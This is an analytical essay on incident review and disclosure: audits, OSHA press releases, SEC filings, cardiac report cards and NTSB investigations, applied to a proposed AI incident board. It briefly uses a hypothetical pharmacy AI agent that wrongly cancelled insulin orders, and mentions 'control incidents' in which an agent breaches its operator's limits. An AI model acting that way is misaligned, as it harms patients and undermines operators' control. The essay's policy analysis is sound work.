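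Severity-triggered review combines process and outcome accountability. Only a bad outcome triggers a review, but investigators can then ask entirely about process. A manager who expects this has reason to make good decisions, but also to keep results just below the severity threshold, perhaps by classifying them as less serious. Reviewing some cases at random would weaken the second incentive, because investigators could then question a careless decision even if it turned out well.

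### Reviews by the people who did the work

The most encouraging laboratory evidence concerns debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which individuals or teams systematically discuss something they have recently done. The US Army has used them for decades. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) is a meta-analysis that, according to Muñoz et al. (2022), found a 25 per cent improvement in performance compared with control groups. Muñoz et al. also cite a later meta-analysis, by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur, which found a larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debrief would score higher than nearly four in five people who had not.

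In *Debriefs increase team performance by 20%*, a summary of the first meta-analysis, the consultant Hirsch reports some support for running debriefs with an objective facilitator and a structured discussion, but no clear evidence that multimedia aids helped. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result, because studies that used a facilitator may also have differed from the others in the task, the participants or the length of the discussion.

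A public inquiry lacks much of what probably makes debriefs effective. In a typical debrief, the people who did a task discuss it soon afterwards and then get to try something similar. An inquiry into the insulin case might publish its report a year later, after the engineer had left, and its readers would be developers whose staff had never seen the test environment. A debrief can also cover what went well, whereas investigators of a severe failure have few successes to study. The most relevant evidence in Muñoz and colleagues' account comes from critical care, where a review by Couper and colleagues found that debriefs improved skills and helped staff apply them to life-threatening problems, but the staff who learned were those who had taken part.

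The debrief studies support having developers hold structured discussions of their own failures and near misses, preferably with a facilitator from outside the team. This is a more modest proposal than public review. An independent board could require such discussions for events too small to justify a full investigation. It would have to be careful about demanding transcripts, since staff are likely to speak less candidly if they expect a prosecutor to read what they say.

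### Who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants. The researchers assigned those plants' auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat a sample of the measurements. The remaining plants kept the existing system.

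Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful type of air pollution. Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, as one would expect if people classify events to stay under a threshold. The reform made auditors report more truthfully and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely called compliant. It also led plants to cut their pollution.

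Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on independence. It took place in a working regulatory system, with real businesses that had something to lose. But the reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck an explanation of why an AI agent cancelled insulin orders. Two competent, honest investigators could disagree about that explanation.

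The Gujarat result is a reason to worry about a system in which developers routinely choose their reviewers and the reviewers depend on being chosen again. It is not evidence that METR or Redwood slanted its findings about OpenAI's models, and both have reputations to protect.

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) tested the effect of inspection itself by comparing 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

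The inspections more likely improved safety than taught firms to hide injuries. If injuries fell by 9 per cent and their total cost by 26 per cent, the average cost of an injury fell by about 19 per cent. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would have raised the average cost of those still reported. The argument is not conclusive, because firms might also have lowered the average by pressing injured employees to return to work sooner.

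These inspections were almost the reverse of a severity-triggered review. The state chose workplaces at random, and inspectors looked for hazards that could still cause an injury. The study is good evidence that outside scrutiny can make firms safer, but it provides little evidence about the value of waiting for a serious accident and then reconstructing what happened.

### Where candour matters and where pressure works

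The field results from Gujarat agree with laboratory findings on how an audience affects judgement. Auditors hired by the plants they audited knew that their clients wanted a number below the limit. The reform gave them a new audience that cared about accuracy and could check their work. Those are close to the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to improve judgement.

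The results seem to conflict on whether the threat of penalties helps. Debriefs and safety inspections both help, though people usually have little to fear from a debrief and inspectors can impose penalties. This may partly be explained by what the reviewer needs to find out. An inspector can see an unguarded saw without the manager's cooperation, but only the team can explain why it ignored an alert. An AI inquiry needs both kinds of information, which is a reason to protect interviews but not logs. None of these experiments compared witnesses with and without testimony protection, so the case for protection still rests on inference.

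There is a similar tension with the economic models, in which extra investigators could lead a developer to stop looking for failures. California's inspectors found hazards themselves, so a firm could not avoid detection by not looking.

In all the field experiments and most of the debrief studies, the people or firms that improved were the ones under review. Supporters of public review also want a report on one developer to change what four others do. A regulator could test this by randomly choosing some incidents of moderate severity to investigate fully and publish, then checking whether other developers fixed the faults in those cases sooner than the faults in the rest. With so few frontier developers, collecting enough incidents for a clear answer might take many years.

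## Natural experiments on publicity and reporting thresholds

Regulators rarely choose at random which failures to publicise, but a fixed threshold can have nearly the same effect. Researchers have used such thresholds, and other sudden changes in what companies must publish, to study how firms respond to publicity.

### Comparing cases on either side of a line

Suppose an agency issues a press release about every company it fines $40,000 or more. Companies fined $5,000 and $200,000 differ in many ways besides publicity, but a company fined $39,500 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $40,500. If safety then improves around the second company but not the first, publicity is the most likely reason. In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, economists plot the outcome against the fine and look for a jump at the cut-off.

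The comparison is unreliable if companies can influence which side of the line they fall on. Suppose that companies with good lawyers bargain their fines down from $42,000 to $39,000. The group just below the line will then contain more of these companies, which may also have better safety managers, and the comparison will reflect those differences as well as the effect of publicity. Bargaining of this kind usually leaves too many fines just under the line and too few just over it, so researchers look for this bunching and check whether the two groups were alike beforehand. Neither check is conclusive, because some companies could be moving up across the line while as many others move down.

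### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects US workplaces and fines those that break safety rules. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). Only about 1 per cent of inspections led to penalties that high. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, uses this cut-off as a natural experiment.

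Companies had little chance to control which side of a cut-off their penalties fell on, because OSHA told only its own staff about the cut-offs. In a 2017 draft, Johnson reports no bunching of penalties around the cut-off, and workplaces just above and just below it had similar records of earlier inspections and violations.

The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations on average if the first workplace's penalty had been above the line. To get the effect of an actual press release, he divided one number by the other:

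0.45 fewer violations ÷ 0.26 more press releases ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per press release

A press release reduced violations at nearby workplaces by 73 per cent from the comparison group's average of 2.36. This estimate assumes that crossing the fine threshold affected violations only through the press release, which seems reasonable because a $40,500 fine is hardly a stronger deterrent than a $39,500 one.

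The effect weakened with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) gives reductions of about 36 per cent within 10 kilometres and 30 per cent within 50. In the draft, press releases had no effect on workplaces in other sectors, however close they were.

Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft of the paper put the number at 40 or more, but it left out workplaces more than five kilometres away and those that OSHA never inspected. The number depends on what one counts, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

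For the most part, the neighbours probably fixed their violations rather than hiding them. Inspectors found the violations themselves, and the effect was about as large in inspections that OSHA had planned in advance as in those prompted by complaints or accidents. Accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, which are hard to hide, also became rarer. Over three years, crossing the threshold prevented 0.13 of these accidents per group of neighbouring workplaces. The comparison groups averaged about 0.28.

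The size of this second effect is not believable, however. Dividing 0.13 by 0.26, as before, gives half an accident prevented per press release, in groups that would otherwise have had only about a quarter of one. Because such accidents are rare, a few chance events can change the estimate a lot, so the result is better evidence that accidents fell than of how much they fell.

At neighbouring workplaces, violations not named in the press releases fell by at least as much as those that were, so the improvement probably didn't come from managers learning about particular hazards. It also depended on workers' bargaining power. In states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues, a press release had almost no effect. Elsewhere it led to 3.8 fewer violations. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly demands from workers who had read the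 news.

OSHA's press releases seem to have deterred firms more than they taught them anything. Deterrence still changed what firms did, including firms that OSHA had not publicised, and that is most of what supporters of public review hope for. But it depended on someone having the power to penalise firms for a bad reputation. In AI, hospitals that can cancel a contract or engineers who can easily find another job might have that power, though how much would vary by developer.

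### Mine-safety records in financial reports

A second US policy put information that was already public in a new place. Mine operators already had to report injuries to the federal mine-safety agency, which posted them online along with its inspectors' citations. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that own mines to repeat their safety records in their financial reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also had to file a prompt notice whenever inspectors issued an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious hazard.

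*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports under the Dodd-Frank Act with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. It also reduced productivity by 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the companies spent time or money on safety and did not just rewrite their reports.

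Christensen and his colleagues call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". When an imminent danger order appeared in a company's SEC filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds cut their holdings in the company by more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website. The typical share price also did worse, by 1.4 percentage points.

This study has no cut-off. It relies on the assumption that, without the new rule, safety at the two groups of mines would have changed in the same way. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Large listed companies could have been improving faster anyway. Mines also report their own injuries, so some of the 13 per cent fall could be concealment. Concealment is a harder explanation for the fall in citations because inspectors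 issue them, and Woody notes that the figure is adjusted for inspection hours.

One idea for trimming SEC disclosure, listed by Mondaq, may provide a further test. It would move mine-safety data from quarterly reports to a separate filing. If injuries then rose at mines with publicly traded owners but not at others, that would greatly strengthen the case that the prominence of the disclosure matters.

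### When the people under scrutiny can choose their cases

The best-known evidence of harm from publicity comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass operations for both hospitals and individual surgeons. Surgeons can improve their rates by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. The published rates adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may notice a danger that the adjustment misses.

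In a 2003 paper, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They concluded that doctors and hospitals had started to select patients, and that the report cards had on balance made patients worse off in the short run, especially the sicker ones. They also found that patients ended up at hospitals better suited to their needs.

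In 2012, Karen Joynt and colleagues reported a similar reluctance to treat. Older patients who had just had a heart attack were less likely to get a procedure to open their blocked arteries in states that published results than in nearby states that did not. Overall death rates were about the same, so some of the procedures that doctors avoided might not have helped, in which case avoiding them did little harm.

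Others dispute that report cards kept patients from surgery. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that elderly New Yorkers had not lost access to bypass surgery or begun leaving the state for it more often, and that deaths after surgery had fallen faster in New York than in the country as a whole. But deaths among surgical patients can fall either because surgeons improve or because they refuse the worst cases. Dranove and his colleagues avoided this problem by following heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, which is a good reason to take their result seriously. However, it comes from the first years of two programmes, and surgeons may have adapted since.

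An AI developer could behave like the choosy surgeon. If a regulator published how many patients each company's stock-management agent harmed, the developer in the pharmacy example could stop selling to hospitals with large intensive-care units, even if those hospitals had the most to gain. Investigations of single cases are less vulnerable to this because investigators can take account of how ill the patient was, but the developer could still withdraw from risky hospitals to avoid an investigation.

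### What disappears below the line

Thresholds also affect what the public can learn from a record. US factories must publish their releases of a toxic chemical only if they make, process or use more than a certain amount of it in a year. For example, a factory might use 10,100 pounds of a solvent with a 10,000-pound threshold, and release 1,000 pounds of it. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 980, its reported releases will fall from 1,000 pounds to nothing, even though its actual releases fell by only 2 per cent.

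Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate how much reporting thresholds mislead people who use these records to judge environmental performance, and found that the effect could be substantial. Academics, regulators and the public all use the records this way, so a mistake about the trend can spread widely.

The public record doesn't show why a factory fell below the reporting threshold. The factory may have found a way to use less solvent, as the law's supporters wanted, but it may also have switched to an equally harmful chemical or had a bad year for sales.

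The government can also change the record by changing the reporting threshold. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a December 2006 rule that aimed to reduce paperwork by letting more facilities file a short form certifying that they need not submit the detailed one. After the change, the detailed forms together would have contained less information about pollution, whether or not pollution had fallen.

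For AI incidents, the remedy would be to keep some information about events below the reporting threshold. A short annual count of these events, or an audit of a random sample, would show whether serious failures had become rarer or were just no longer being made public.

### Letting the company decide what matters

In securities law, the reporting threshold is "materiality". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a company's shares. The company makes this judgement first, though it can face penalties for misleading investors.

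Since December 2023, listed US companies have had to report material cyber incidents under a heading called Item 1.05. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the deadline is four business days after the company decides the incident is material. A company that takes three weeks to decide therefore has three weeks and four business days to report, although the SEC expects it to decide promptly.

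Some companies began using Item 1.05, the mandatory heading, for incidents they had not judged to be material. In May 2024 SEC staff discouraged this and pointed companies to a voluntary heading, Item 8.01, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Greenberg Traurig (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed new incidents since April 2024, of which 26 used the voluntary heading and 15 the mandatory one. ComplianceHub (2026), citing Debevoise, reports that 50 companies had used the voluntary heading and 29 the mandatory one between the rule taking effect and May 2026. Most incidents first disclosed under the voluntary heading were never moved to the mandatory one.

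The SEC had asked companies to use the voluntary heading, so this doesn't necessarily mean they were classifying incidents as below the reporting threshold to hide them. A company that wanted to hide an incident would be unlikely to announce it under another heading. The incidents that companies reported under neither heading are more worrying, and we can't tell from these figures how many there were.

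### AI incidents in company filings

For AI, researchers do have a second count of incidents to compare with the filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which collects them mainly from press reports. They were able to match 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies, and searched each company's SEC filings from the 12 months after the incident.

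| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm involved. Two of the four incidents that companies named had very large costs. Zillow lost about $304 million winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy homes, and General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its driverless-taxi company. To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures.

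Severe incidents appeared in the filings slightly more often than those that did limited harm. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents, or their legal consequences, and 4 of the 215 limited-harm ones. With so few disclosures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Someone who read only the filings would have missed nearly all of these events. This doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because no US rule specifically required them to report AI incidents, and most of the events were probably too small to interest investors.

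*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covered more incidents but used an easier test, checking only whether companies had mentioned the right type of risk. It examined 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after. In half of them, the company mentioned the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves.

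Coverage of risk types is improving quickly. Filings missed 68 per cent of incidents in 2022 and 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies may be learning what can go wrong with AI, or their lawyers may have lengthened the list of warnings.

The evidence favours the lawyers. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents where the company had mentioned that type of risk in its warnings both before and after the incident. The wording stayed the same in 378 cases, and in another 368 it changed without adding anything about that type of risk. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings became a weaker guide to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

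Companies are more willing to share good news than bad. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 company announcements to the SEC about AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive.

Materiality also depends on company size. A loss of $20 million could ruin a start-up, but Amazon's investors would barely notice it. This may be why Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. A review triggered by materiality would tend to investigate small companies but not large ones after the same injury. Reporting rules for automated-vehicle crashes avoid this by basing their thresholds on the crash. Securities law also covers only companies with obligations to the SEC. OpenAI was outside Allmendinger and colleagues' sample because it was private, but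 it had more incidents in their data than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Publishing a violation and publishing an investigation

The information published in these cases was a fine, an injury record, a death rate or a warning to investors. None was an account of why a particular failure happened, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about public review.

When OSHA publicised a missing guardrail, other employers already knew, or could easily find out, that they needed guardrails. The press release only had to give them a stronger reason to install them. A report on the pharmacy case would have to include something other developers might not know, for example that a shared template put live passwords into their test environments. To judge whether the report worked, researchers would check whether live passwords disappeared faster than other security flaws. Johnson looked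 for this kind of pattern after the OSHA press releases and did not find it.

OSHA's inspectors had already seen the hazards when the press office wrote its release, so the threat of shame could not deprive them of evidence. But that threat could make witnesses less candid with investigators who rely on interviews. Johnson's results are therefore a good argument for publicising violations that a regulator can prove from its own inspections or from logs, but a much weaker one for using an investigation's report as a punishment.

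OSHA also kept its threshold secret, which isn't possible when a threshold triggers a legal duty to investigate. Developers would know the threshold, and if they also classified their own incidents, they would be in much the same position as a company deciding whether a cyber incident is material. Letting someone else classify the event would help. In the pharmacy case, the hospital could decide whether the patient's injury was serious, since it has the chart and less to lose from an investigation of the developer. Researchers could then directly measure the effect of publishing an investigation by comparing what other developers did after incidents just above the threshold with what they did after incidents just below it.

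## How transport accident boards work and what their record shows

Transport boards published investigations of severe failures long before OSHA began naming dangerous workplaces. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) grew out of a 1926 law that required the Department of Commerce to investigate aircraft accidents, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Congress created the board within the Department of Transportation in 1967. It separated the board from the department in 1974 because the department also regulates transport and its own mistakes may contribute to an accident. People who propose a review board for AI often have the NTSB in mind.

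### From the crash to the recommendations

An airline must tell the NTSB immediately about any accident and about certain dangerous incidents, such as a fire in flight. It must also preserve the evidence until investigators take charge of it.

For a major crash, the NTSB sends a team, which splits into groups that each study one subject. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB formed 13 groups, including ones for air traffic control and human performance, as Francis (2026) describes in *Preventing the Next Tragedy*. The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), but in 2025 it sent investigators to only 242.

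The NTSB then invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join the investigation as parties. The parties usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and they supply engineers who know the equipment. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB can expel a party that breaks the rules. RAND researchers who reviewed the board around 2000 warned that a party expecting lawsuits has a conflict of interest. The NTSB accepts that risk because it cannot employ an expert on every aircraft. An AI board would face the same choice and would have even fewer outside experts to call on.

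The groups put their factual reports, interviews and data into a public docket. In important cases the NTSB also questions witnesses at a public hearing. The hearing on the Washington collision took 33 hours over three days.

NTSB staff then analyze the facts. Parties can propose conclusions but do not take part in the analysis. For some reports, the board's members then meet in public and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. They did this for only 18 reports in 2025, and staff issued the other 1,418 on the board's behalf.

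The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the Department of Transportation. The NTSB grades each recipient's replies as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient has acted or the board stops pursuing it.

### What a court may hear

Under US law, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the board's own report, which contains the analysis and the probable cause, but allow both sides to use the investigators' factual reports.

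A passenger's family can therefore use the maintenance records, flight data and wreckage measurements. They can question the airline's staff themselves and hire an expert who reaches the same conclusion as the board. NTSB investigators may testify about facts they observed but may not give opinions on the cause. Cockpit voice recordings have extra protection. The NTSB publishes a transcript, and a court can let the parties hear the recording in private if they need it for a fair trial.

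This protects the board's conclusions much more than it protects witnesses. The controller on duty during the Washington collision told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes before it. His statement is now public in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy's testimony to a Senate committee, and a lawyer could ask him about it under oath.

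The American rule is thus a poor example of testimony protection. Its main benefit is that a vote by the board can't decide a lawsuit, so companies have somewhat less reason to fight over the wording of the published cause. They still have some reason to, because it can affect a settlement or a share price.

Vehicles carry recorders, so investigators also depend less on people's candour than they would in many other fields. In 2025 the NTSB finished extracting data from 529 recorders and other devices. Investigations suffer when there is no recorder. After a Boston streetcar passed a red signal and derailed in 2024, the NTSB could not establish why, because the car had no cameras. The transit authority then began installing them on all its streetcars.

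### Which accidents trigger an investigation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the main international rules for investigating aviation accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The annex defines an accident as an event between boarding and leaving an aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone, does major structural damage, or leaves the aircraft missing or out of reach. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate that an accident was highly likely. The EU's 2016 rail safety directive uses numerical thresholds instead.

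| Rule | Threshold | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO, accident | Death, serious injury, major structural damage or missing aircraft | Mandatory |
| ICAO, serious incident | High probability of an accident | Mandatory for aircraft over 2,250 kg, recommended for lighter ones |
| EU rail, serious accident | Collision or derailment with one death, five serious injuries or €2 million of damage | Mandatory |
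| EU rail, lesser events | Could have been a serious accident in slightly different conditions | Discretionary |
| NTSB, freight trains | Death or significant property damage | Mandatory |
| NTSB, roads | Crashes the board selects, including some with automated cars | Discretionary |

Annex 13 counts a death if it follows within 30 days of the accident. It classes an injury as serious if, among other things, the person is in hospital for more than 48 hours. The patient in the pharmacy example spent two days in intensive care, almost exactly at that threshold, so the hour at which a doctor discharged her could determine whether anyone investigated. The rail directive would not require an investigation of her case, because its threshold is a death or five serious injuries.

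The damage criterion can trigger an investigation even when hardly anyone is hurt. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB investigated, found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four critical bolts, and made 19 new recommendations. A threshold based only on deaths and serious injuries would have missed this case, although all 177 people on board had been in danger. AI systems have no obvious equivalent of structural damage, but the best candidate may be the control incident, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits.

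A mandatory trigger works only if investigators have time to respond. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025. Its annual report has an appendix of about 20 pages listing legally required pipeline and railway investigations it did not complete, most of them freight-train accidents in which nobody died but the damage exceeded a reporting limit. In effect, the NTSB's staff shortage makes part of its mandatory trigger discretionary. The NTSB does publish the list, so outsiders can see what it skipped.

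Broad triggers also use up effort on cases from which the industry learns little. Of the 1,357 aviation reports that the NTSB issued in 2025, six led to new recommendations. The others may still be useful as data, for example to show that one type of engine keeps failing. But a new AI board that had to investigate everything above a low threshold could easily spend its first years on routine reports.

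### How often recipients follow the advice

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000. Recipients carried out 82 per cent of the closed recommendations. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent.

These rates look better than they should because they leave out recommendations that are still open. If an agency stalls on a recommendation for decades, the success rate does not fall until the board closes it as a failure. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with a reply that the NTSB considered unacceptable. The NTSB closed only seven as failures that year.

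The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, had 60 of those 197. Of the recommendations to the FAA that the NTSB closed in 2025, nine had an acceptable outcome and six did not. In one case, the NTSB wanted a single set of safety standards for all commercial air tours. The FAA said that other rules it had made were enough, so the board closed the recommendation with an unacceptable outcome.

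Even a fully accepted recommendation may not change much. The NTSB recommended that the pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published one in 2025, and the NTSB counts the recommendation as adopted, but that doesn't show whether any pipeline company changed its practice.

Many changes also happen without a recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. After two gas explosions in Jackson, Mississippi, in January 2024, the gas company found and repaired 2,206 underground leaks in the city. The company clearly learned from the explosions, though it was the one under investigation. Acceptance rates for the NTSB's recommendations are decent evidence that people take it seriously, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented.

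### Do airlines learn from accidents?

Two statistical studies of US airlines come closer to answering this. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) used accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997 to compare airlines whose earlier troubles had varied causes with airlines whose troubles had similar ones. An airline whose five incidents were all put down to pilot error may just tell its pilots to be careful. If the five involved maintenance, weather, training, fuel and air traffic control, its managers have to think harder about how the airline works.

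Varied causes tended to precede lower accident rates, but mainly at specialist airlines, which had a narrow range of operations. Generalist airlines seemed to learn more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. This gives some support to investigations that look past the last error. But the variety might also reflect which airlines had more thorough investigators or more honest staff, so it isn't clear that the variety itself lowered accident rates.

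In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley compared each airline with itself over time, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

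Luck alone could produce part of the finding on an airline's own accidents. Suppose an airline has six accidents in six years, purely by chance, and two of them fall in the same year. The other five years then average 0.8 accidents, so the airline seems to do better outside its bad year even though it has learned nothing. The finding on other airlines' accidents is less open to this problem, and it matters more for public review because it suggests that a failure at one firm can make others safer.

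The result for near misses fits Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, which found that people treat a lucky escape much like a success. It is also fairly robust to bias from changes in reporting. If an airline improved its safety and its reporting at the same time, recorded near misses would rise while accidents fell, and the airline would seem to have learned from near misses even if it had not. This bias would exaggerate learning, yet the study found no learning from the less alarming events.

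Neither study can separate the effect of an accident from the effect of its investigation. The NTSB investigates almost every US airline accident, so there are almost no uninvestigated ones for comparison. Airlines might have learned just as much from newspapers and their own engineers without the investigations.

Falling accident rates have the same weakness. US road deaths per mile driven have fallen by roughly three quarters since the late 1960s, although the NTSB investigates only a small selection of road crashes. Seat belts, better cars and drink-driving laws account for much of the fall. In aviation, some of the other causes of progress are hard to separate from the boards' work, because the boards recommended some of the equipment that improved safety. A researcher who adjusted for better technology would therefore remove part of the boards' effect, but without the adjustment she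 would credit them with progress that manufacturers might have made anyway.

The EU's rail thresholds might allow a better test, like the one Johnson ran on OSHA's press releases. Researchers could compare what railways did after derailments that caused just under and just over €2 million of damage. There would be few cases, and because the investigating body estimates the damage, it could raise its estimate for a case that interested it. But researchers would at least have an investigated group to compare with a mostly uninvestigated one.

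### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport (DCA). An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. The controller asked the jet's crew to switch runways, and their new path crossed the helicopter's. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

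Several people could be blamed for what happened in the last two minutes. The helicopter's instructor pilot said twice that he could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed both times. When the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, they did not hear those words because someone on board was pressing the transmit button. The helicopter was also above the maximum altitude for its route. The controller was handling up to 12 aircraft because his supervisor had combined two positions, even though there were enough staff to separate them.

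*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on 27 January 2026, two days before the anniversary of the collision. (A later statement by Homendy gives the number of findings as 75.) According to Skores, who covered the final report for CNN, the probable cause begins with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed such routes or the data on them, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. A root cause analysis should trace an accident back to failures like these, and an investigator inside the transport department would have found it much harder to publish them.

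The FAA had plenty of warning. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. There were about 944,000 commercial flights into and out of the airport in that period. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

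No accident had happened, so the rule for accidents did not apply. Each close call could pass for a success because one pilot had seen the other aircraft and avoided it. Homendy testified that pilots had kept themselves apart so often that a controller would find it harder to notice the time they did not. Most of the 15,214 events were routine individually, but so many at one place should have led to an investigation. ICAO's definitions of an accident and a serious incident are not designed to cover an accumulation of such events.

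If a dozen other airports had similar figures and no collision, it would be harder to say that the warning was obvious before the accident, but the practice could still be called dangerous. A comparison of helicopter routes across the country would help show how unusual the figures were, and Congress may soon order one.

The investigation quickly produced one change. On 7 March 2025, 37 days after the collision, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations to the FAA about the helicopter route. According to the annual report, the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The change was cheap, affected one airport, and came while the collision had national attention.

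### Eleven months of argument in Congress

A much older recommendation was harder to carry out. Aircraft near busy airports must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of other aircraft, is optional. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the NTSB had recommended ADS-B In several times over two decades, including after a midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, but the FAA had not required it. Homendy told the senators that the 2025 accident would not have happened if the jet had carried ADS-B In.

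This is a serious failure to learn, though more in the follow-up than in the investigations. The case drew attention because it ended in disaster. There may be other refused recommendations that never mattered, but those would not have led to hearings.

The military could switch off ADS-B Out for sensitive missions, but the Black Hawk was flying without it on a training flight. Investigators found that the helicopter's system would not have worked even if the crew had turned it on, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

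The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have made ADS-B In compulsory and restricted the military's exemption. The Pentagon had supported it but withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026, citing costs and unspecified security risks, according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the required two thirds of votes cast.

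Some opponents worried about the cost to owners of small aircraft. Homendy replied that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, while fitting the system to an airliner costs about $50,000. The fair comparison is between the cost for the whole fleet and the number of collisions the system would prevent, rather than between the cost per aircraft and 67 lives. That number of collisions is uncertain because they are very rare.

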